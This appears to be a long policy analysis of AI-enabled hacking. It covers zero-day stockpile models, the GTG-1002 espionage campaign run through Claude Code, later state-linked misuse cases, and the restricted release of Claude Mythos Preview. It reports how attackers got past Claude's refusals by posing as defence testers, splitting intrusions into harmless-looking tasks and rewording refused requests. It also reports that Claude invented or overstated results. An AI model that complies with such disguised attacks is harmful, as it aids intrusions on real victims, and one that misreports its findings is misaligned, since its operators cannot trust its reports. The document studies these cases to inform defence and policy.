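BUSBY found about 20 exploitable flaws a year between 2007 and 2013. If flaws last 6.9 years on average, 14.5 percent are lost each year (1 ÷ 6.9), and the stockpile would level off at about 138 (20 ÷ 0.145). At RAND's other annual loss rate, 5.7 percent, it would level off at about 350.

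The two RAND figures differ partly because they cover different exploits. The average life comes from a statistical model of 127 exploits that were clearly either still secret or publicly known. The 5.7 percent is the median over one-year periods, which vary widely. It is calculated from a set that also includes flaws of uncertain status and flaws that disappeared when the software's maker rewrote the code. Developers told RAND that they lose more exploits to such rewriting than to rediscovery, so 5.7 percent understates the total loss.

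Putting the 12.7 percent from *Taking Stock* into the formula gives about 157, but this result is doubtful because the 12.7 percent is not a yearly rate. People stop reporting a public flaw once the maker has fixed it, but a secret flaw stays open for others to find year after year.

The table starts from 138 flaws and shows what happens if AI speeds up finds and losses. The multipliers are illustrations and not forecasts.

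| Effect of AI | Found per year | Yearly loss rate | Steady stockpile | Average life of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2017 estimates) | 20 | 14.5% | 138 | 6.9 years |
| Finds and losses both five times higher | 100 | 72.5% | 138 | 1.4 years |
| Finds five times higher, losses twice as high | 100 | 29% | 345 | 3.5 years |
| Finds twice as high, losses five times higher | 40 | 72.5% | 55 | 1.4 years |
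| Finds unchanged, losses five times higher | 20 | 72.5% | 28 | 1.4 years |

If AI raises both rates equally, the stockpile stays the same size but turns over much faster, which matters for an agency that wants to use one flaw for a long time. At the 2017 loss rate, a flaw has about a 48 percent chance of surviving five years, roughly as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. At five times that rate, the chance is under 3 percent. The agency would have to keep finding new ways into the same targets and depend much more on its supply of models and staff.

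The last row describes an agency that goes without AI while everyone else uses it. Even if the agency makes no mistakes, its stockpile of flaws shrinks from 138 to about 81 after one year and 54 after two, because others keep finding the same flaws. An agency may therefore need access to good models just to keep its stockpile from shrinking.

The calculation assumes that flaws never run out, although AI could eventually clean up old code faster than programmers add new mistakes. It also assumes that a hundred flaws are more useful than ten, although an attacker may need only one good way into a target. Ablon and Bogart thought that a few spares would often be enough, and that any serious attacker could already get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

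The loss rate appears to be rising. In January 2026, only one of the twelve OpenSSL flaws AISLE found had also been reported by others, compared with three of five in April. AISLE had reported one of those three on 6 January, and Anthropic reported it independently 63 days later. OpenSSL credits both. If a spy agency had found that flaw in January and kept it secret, Anthropic's report would have ended the secrecy in March. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese company, independently reported the other two, so the ability to find such flaws is not confined to the United States.

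Seventeen flaws in one library are a small sample, and people who report flaws may be crowding into the same famous projects. People disagree about how general the pattern is. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat says that independent groups using language models are reporting the same flaws even during the embargo, the period in which maintainers keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix (Lang, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). A contributor signing as ROI AI replied in the same discussion that there was little evidence of duplicates. The contributor had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and its maintainers had not yet called any of them a duplicate.

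An average also hides differences between flaws. Suppose an agency finds 100 a year. Rivals can find 80 of these with their own tools, so those last only six months on average, while the other 20 still last 6.9 years. The stockpile settles at 40 short-lived flaws and 138 long-lived ones, so a fifth of the flaws found each year make up more than three-quarters of the stockpile. A better model or system is therefore most valuable for the flaws that nobody else can find. The curl results suggest that some exist, at least for a while, since AISLE found six after two leading companies' tools had found none.

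Agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process have more reason to disclose a flaw if a commercial model can find it, because the secret probably won't last and Americans are exposed in the meantime. They have more reason to keep a flaw secret if commercial tools have searched the same code and missed it, though they would have to repeat that test as the tools improve.

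## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Some state hackers appear to use commercial AI models made in a rival country. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms "a handful" of break-ins but names no victims.

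### How the campaign worked

The attackers built an agentic framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the attackers claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Each job also looked harmless on its own. The deception worked until the activity had gone on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems.

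Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Very little |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on more systems | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
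| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote up the targets' systems, the credentials and the stolen data | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and looking around. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

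Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. The company based the percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests but did not publish the calculation. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which must have taken skilled people some time. It is therefore a better guide to how much labour AI saves on each extra target than to how much of the operation could have run without experts.

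Most of the attackers' tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The custom software mainly connected these to Claude. Anthropic says that GTG-1002 relied very little on advanced exploit development. Comparing a few hours with the five months of one expert's time that Google's experts estimated for preparing the tools for a major attack may therefore overstate how much time AI saved. The campaign is evidence that AI can carry out fairly ordinary intrusions with little human effort, but it is much weaker evidence about the hardest ones.

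Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, just as XBOW had to build validators for its bug reports. Such errors are riskier for a spy than for a bug hunter, because a failed login can alert the target. Anthropic considers them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

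### What outsiders doubted

Security companies that expose a hacking group normally publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can check their systems. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that a specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly anything in Anthropic's report could be verified, including which tools the attackers used and what they stole.

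The attribution to China is just as hard to check. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the hackers. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists the campaign and describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". MITRE based its entry on published reports rather than its own investigation.

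Other critics thought Anthropic had something to gain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so it had an interest too. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, said its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan noticed that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

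Anthropic also made a large error in its first summary of the GTG-1002 campaign, saying that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. But a company that only wanted to advertise would probably not have reported that its safeguards had failed and that its model made things up.

The campaign was also less novel than some headlines suggested. In October 2025, the security company Volexity reported with high confidence that a group believed to have links to China was using language models. It based this assessment partly on the group's nonsensical decisions. Volexity did publish indicators, but it described models that assisted hackers, while Anthropic claimed that a model had done most of the work itself. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted Anthropic's claim, because it would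 mean that attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else can.

China denied the accusation when a Bloomberg reporter asked about it at a press conference in Beijing on 14 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for its attribution, but he gave no evidence that the attribution was wrong.

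Anthropic's best reply came ten months later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes indicators of compromise for several new cases. A second company had already described the method used in one of them. The report makes the general claim that state hackers delegate work to Claude much more believable, but the details of GTG-1002 still rest on Anthropic's word.

### Later reports on state-linked accounts

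The clearest successor to GTG-1002 is a Russian operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that ties the operator to Midnight Blizzard. Western governments link that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service and blame it for the SolarWinds campaign. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers took email from at least eight organisations and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

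The group used AI at every stage. Agents checked whether security products could recognise the group's malicious software and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. A person still chose each target. Microsoft also saw part of this activity. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, it described how the group reached its targets through hotel Wi-Fi.

Chinese-speaking operators ran a second espionage operation, GTG-10007. They probably live in Changsha, and at least two are undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search around the clock for flaws, including in products that companies use to detect intruders. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It is less clear whether they worked for the state. They collected material that matched the state's intelligence priorities and scouted foreign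 governments' networks, but Anthropic says all the victims of their hands-on break-ins were inside China.

Other state-linked users wanted to use Claude for surveillance. A local Chinese state security bureau used it to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it ties to Iran's security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude's safeguards were uneven. It refused some requests, but in one Chinese case the user got past a refusal by rewording the request, and Claude then named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

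Reports from other AI companies mostly describe more modest help with hacking. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user who had its models write basic programs, of low to middling quality, for controlling infected machines (The Stack). Microsoft found North Korean hackers using language models to research known vulnerabilities and profile valuable targets (CSIS). North Koreans who take remote jobs at Western companies under false names have used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI confirmed that they used its models for interview preparation and coding assignments.

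In early 2026, CSIS concluded from these findings that Russia and China had mainly refined abilities they already had, and that autonomous attacks were still largely aspirational. The judgement about autonomous attacks looks dated, because AI carried out or coordinated the operation in most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report. However, Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such operations are. In a separate analysis, Anthropic says it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number that worked for states is not public.

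The companies' reports also differ because each company sees a different part of an attack. Microsoft and Google run email and cloud services that attackers break into, so they can watch an attack from the victim's side. Anthropic mostly sees what the attacker asks Claude to do, which makes it easier to measure how much work AI did and harder to confirm the damage.

### What a state reveals by using a rival's model

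Claude runs on servers that Anthropic uses, so every instruction from a hacker passes through the company's systems, along with any file or stolen data the hacker wants Claude to read. By contrast, a password cracker run on a private computer sends nothing to its developers. Anthropic can keep a record, ban the account, warn the victims and inform its government. During the ten days after it detected GTG-1002, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

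Such a record can be better than a victim's, because an organisation that discovers a break-in sees only what happened on its own network. Anthropic could see about 30 targets, most of which the attackers apparently never entered. It could also see how much of the work people did and where they stepped in. Claude kept orderly notes, which helped the hackers hand work from one operator to another and later helped Anthropic's investigators.

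Users also give away information about themselves. In the Changsha case, Anthropic learned that one operator had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. A second user revealed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. A third, whom Anthropic linked to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, was building software to plan attacks on air defences. Partway through, this user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The scenario may have been only a demonstration, but a foreign intelligence agency would still want to know about it.

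A state that looks for zero-days with a rival's model also has to share its work with a foreign company, which the NSA did not have to do with EternalBlue. The company may see a flaw while the model is still working on it and could tell the software's maker, whose fix would make the flaw useless against anyone who installed it.

### What the provider cannot see

The provider sees only the part of an operation that runs through its model. GTG-1002's operators could have planned the campaign, checked the results and used the stolen secrets without mentioning any of this to Claude. A group can also divide its work among several companies' models, so that no provider sees enough to recognise an attack. Users can also keep the tools Claude writes for them. A consultant used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and banning the account did not affect the finished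 system, which runs on local computers with a different model.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there have to disguise their location, which also makes them harder to identify.

| Means of access | What it hides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts under false identities | The user's name and country | Shared patterns of activity can link the accounts, and the company can demand proof of identity |
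| A reseller | Which of many customers sent a request | The reseller may keep the exchanges and sell them |
| A stolen access key | The fact that the user is not a legitimate customer | The owner may discover the theft and cancel the key |
| A service that stores no requests | What users asked in the past | Activity outside the service can still expose the user |

These methods can work well together. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous and traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network. The operator was back within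 days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. A hacking group could buy access the same way.

Resellers have many spare accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, a practice called distillation. A few hackers would need far fewer accounts and would presumably be harder to notice.

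However, a spy service that hides from Anthropic behind a reseller takes on a new risk, because it has to trust someone who is already breaking the rules for money. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI companies as training data. Others have secretly supplied a cheaper model while stealing the customer's login details.

Choosing a Chinese AI company did not always keep a user's requests from reaching an American one. Anthropic reports that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army, who asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The user had uploaded data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military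 sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working credentials for a Russian government database. The requests came from an IT operator handling data for an agency associated with the defence ministry.

Anthropic competes with both companies and has an interest in stricter rules against distillation. In the week of Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA also said that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Their statement supports Anthropic's account of distillation in general, but not necessarily the claim that military users' data reached Claude.

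### Why capable services took the risk

After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, the security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at this work than the Chinese models available in 2025. Chinese companies' use of Claude also suggests this. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation campaign between May and July 2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek wanted Claude's answers partly as training data, but they also served them to customers, which they would have had less reason to do if their own models had been just as good.

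The attackers may also have thought they had little to lose. They used common tools, so Anthropic could not expose a rare exploit that had taken years to develop. A banned account is easy to replace, and Beijing could deny involvement. The NSA probably lost more when the Buckeye group copied the agency's tools, which had taken a lot of work to build.

Some operators may not have weighed the risk as carefully as an agency's headquarters would. Anthropic suspects that contractors, rather than state employees, ran two of the Chinese surveillance operations it found. A contractor with a deadline might use the most convenient tool and leave the client to bear the consequences. Nobody has said publicly whether GTG-1002's operators were contractors.

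State-linked users were still taking the risk in 2026, after GTG-1002 became public. The Russian case is especially significant because Midnight Blizzard is among the most capable groups known and was using Claude against some of Russia's most important targets. But threat reports include only the users a company has caught. A careful agency might use Claude for routine work and run its best operations with an open-weight model on its own machines, which would leave no trace with the developer. The researcher who modelled the targets in Taiwan was already running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude.

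Anthropic found hackers using its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for attacks, but none using its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The extra safeguards on the strongest models may have kept hackers out, or the weaker models may have been good enough for stealing email and passwords. Anthropic may also have missed some hackers who used the strongest models.

American companies' lead in AI models has therefore not stopped rival states from using those models. But it lets the companies, and any government they inform, see some of those states' operations and interrupt them for a while. This advantage will last only as long as American models are better than the alternatives by enough to justify the risk of being detected.

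## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the software's flaws before anyone else had a model that good at hacking. State hackers had used Anthropic's earlier models by opening accounts under false names, but the public could not open accounts for this one.

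### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If this is right, any company that builds an equally good general model should expect it to be good at hacking too.

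To search for flaws, they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Then they started many copies of the model on different files, prompting each with little more than a request to find a security flaw. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

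The oldest flaw found with Mythos Preview was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could send a start number about two billion away from any real one, which made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow and treat the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on the list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

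### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues also describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that they think would be hard to exploit. But Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits that give an attacker access.

In one test, Anthropic asked its previous best model, Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits ran in a stand-alone version of the engine. Firefox runs the engine inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions, so a real attacker would need another exploit to get out.

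A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, shows how different the two skills are. The flaw was simple. The system copied data from the network into a space too small to hold it. This gave an attacker only about 304 bytes to work with, but the exploit needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview split the exploit across 15 requests, each of which wrote 32 bytes into the system's memory, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The exploit gave someone without a password complete control of the machine.

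This skill did not require an expert user. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote machine, went home, and had a working exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to write exploits one of the main reasons for restricting it. They were most worried that it could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

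Carlini and colleagues expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzing did. In the short term, they think attackers might gain more, especially if AI companies release models like this one carelessly. Restricting the model was meant to give defenders a head start.

Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because over 99 percent of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic withheld the details. It did publish hashes, which are short codes computed from its private reports. Once a report is public, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. Britain's AI Security Institute did test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier ones.

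### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which also competes with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

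On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

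The partners mostly searched their own code, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Before reporting a flaw to a project's maintainers, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduced it, rated its severity again and checked whether a fix already existed. Some maintainers preferred to get reports without this human check, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 such reports. Anthropic would normally publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a fix came sooner, about 45 days after the fix.

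By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more informative because people outside the company checked most of the sample.

| Open-source flaws as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate, all severities | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate, high or critical | 6,202 |
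| Of those 6,202, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Mythos Preview therefore rarely invented a flaw but often exaggerated how serious it was. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the model did much worse in the larger sample.

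Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then, and it knew of fixes for 75. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic said few fixes were known because most of the 90-day periods had not ended, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. These reasons are all plausible, but Schneier is right that readers had to take the total of 10,000 on trust, especially since it came from partners who had published little about their findings.

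### Would other models have found the same flaws?

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Restricting Mythos does little to keep flaws from attackers if they can find the same flaws with another model.

The most striking evidence for a jump is Epoch AI's count of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free credits and more money from OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Epoch's count does not adjust for this spending, so the rise could reflect a better model, more spending on the search for vulnerabilities, or both.

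Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the most detailed account. In one version of the browser, it fixed 22 security flaws it had found with Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it fixed 271 it had found with an early Mythos Preview (Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*). Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla changed its method as well as its model between the two tests, so the twelvefold rise on the same browser can't be credited to the model alone. It built its own harness, the software that runs the model and tests its findings, and spread the work across many machines. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and the better harness. It says that each new model improved every stage of the process, but not how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with the final set-up.

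Mozilla's engineers also gave a high severity rating to any crash that looked dangerous, generally without trying to turn it into an attack, so the ratings are not a count of working exploits. Some earlier repairs also held up. Mythos Preview repeatedly tried one known way out of the sandbox and failed because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the browser. Mozilla thought the model was as good as the best human researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that such a researcher could not have found.

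Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, compared the models more directly. It tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories and ran other leading models through the same harness. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually stopped before combining them into an attack. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and prove that the attack worked. Its reports also contained fewer vague suspicions, so Cloudflare's staff spent less time checking them.

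Using the same harness removes one of the problems with Mozilla's comparison. However, Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to adapt its harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Cloudflare also gave no figures for the overlap.

The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing, or simulated attacks on the company's products, in under three weeks. Epoch quotes this among its evidence on Mythos. But the company was describing several frontier models, including OpenAI's, so the result is better evidence of what frontier models can do in general than of what Mythos can do.

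AISLE, the start-up whose system found many of the OpenSSL flaws, tested the opposite claim, that cheap models are good enough. It gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, told them what the function did and where its data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors.

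This test used the same flaw but gave AISLE's models the faulty function, which Mythos Preview had to find among a great deal of sound code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that AISLE's models also got hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Fort acknowledged in his original post that the tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

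A reader then suggested giving the models the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE tried this three times with each of six models, and only one correctly called the code safe every time. Three reported a flaw in every run. A model that calls nearly everything dangerous will also spot the real flaws, but someone has to sort through its false alarms. Fort sees this as support for his view that the surrounding system matters most.

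AISLE later built a simple scanner that runs small models over a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of the objection about the search. The new flaws are better evidence than the old one, which AISLE already knew about when it built the scanner.

The older Claude model, Opus 4.6, also reproduced one of the showcased flaws, the one in OpenBSD, in all three runs of a test by the security company Vidoc. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time (The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*).

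Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code on behalf of the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, and the model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and the fifth an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

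Epoch infers from this that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could find. That explanation would be fair if almost no flaws had remained, but SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a curl release weeks later fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. AISLE found one of them, which had been in the code since 2001, so the Mythos scan must have missed it. The curl result is therefore evidence that one scan with Mythos Preview was not thorough. It can't be used to compare the model with the earlier tools, because they searched first and found the easier flaws.

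Anthropic's internal test comes closest to a controlled comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. The older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the most severe grade, in which the attacker takes control of the program, on ten targets, while the older models never did. Each model had the same targets and number of runs, but the cost per run probably differed, and a mild crash is often not a security flaw.

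This evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, perhaps by a factor of about two given the same number of attempts, and that much of the surge came from money and better harnesses. Its advantage in writing exploits was much larger. Attackers could still find flaws with other AI models, but restricting Mythos Preview could keep them from using the best tool for exploiting those flaws.

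### A lead held on purpose

Anthropic did not intend to keep its lead for long, and in June it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It had also written in April that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", so it had a national advantage in mind as well as a safer internet. But the programme was poorly suited to pursuing dominance, because the partners were using the model to fix vulnerabilities that American spies might otherwise have exploited.

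The restriction depended on controlling who had access, because the model did not reliably screen requests. The Glasswing version lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. Cloudflare found that it sometimes refused legitimate security work, then accepted the same request when staff reworded it.

Anthropic then widened access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use what |
|---|---|
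| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced access for about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with cyber tasks blocked |
| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code |
| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, which included Mythos 5.1 |

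Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When someone asks Fable 5 for help with a risky cyber or biology task, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

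Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had stopped trying to distinguish defenders' requests from attackers', which is difficult because both may want to know whether a flaw is exploitable. Blocking almost all such requests is easier, though it also blocks honest defenders.

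The August release dealt with that problem by limiting what users received. Customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not prompt the model directly or ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. But customers still got a detailed description of each flaw, which would help an attacker who had another way to write the exploit.

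OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the closest competitor to Mythos Preview, to the public with safeguards, although Epoch judged it clearly weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners got. OpenAI also began testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. Both companies thus had a public model with limits on hacking and a more capable one for approved users. But Anthropic could not decide alone how long attackers would have to wait for a model like Mythos Preview, since OpenAI or any other company could release a comparable one whenever it chose.

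Defenders had nine weeks between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, and some partners had started several weeks before the announcement. Defenders had even longer before anyone outside the programme could use a model of this class for security work. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

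A volunteer project could do much less with the same interval. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but was still waiting weeks later, so someone else ran the scan for him. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, as he wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but in June it was giving those tools to about 200.

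## How large the lead is and how long it lasts

Public tests give a rough idea of whether rivals are catching up with Claude Mythos Preview as fast as Anthropic expected. The best come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and tests models from several companies and countries on the same exercises.

### The Last Ones

A capture-the-flag test covers one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps to work in order. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

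In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared that limit, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

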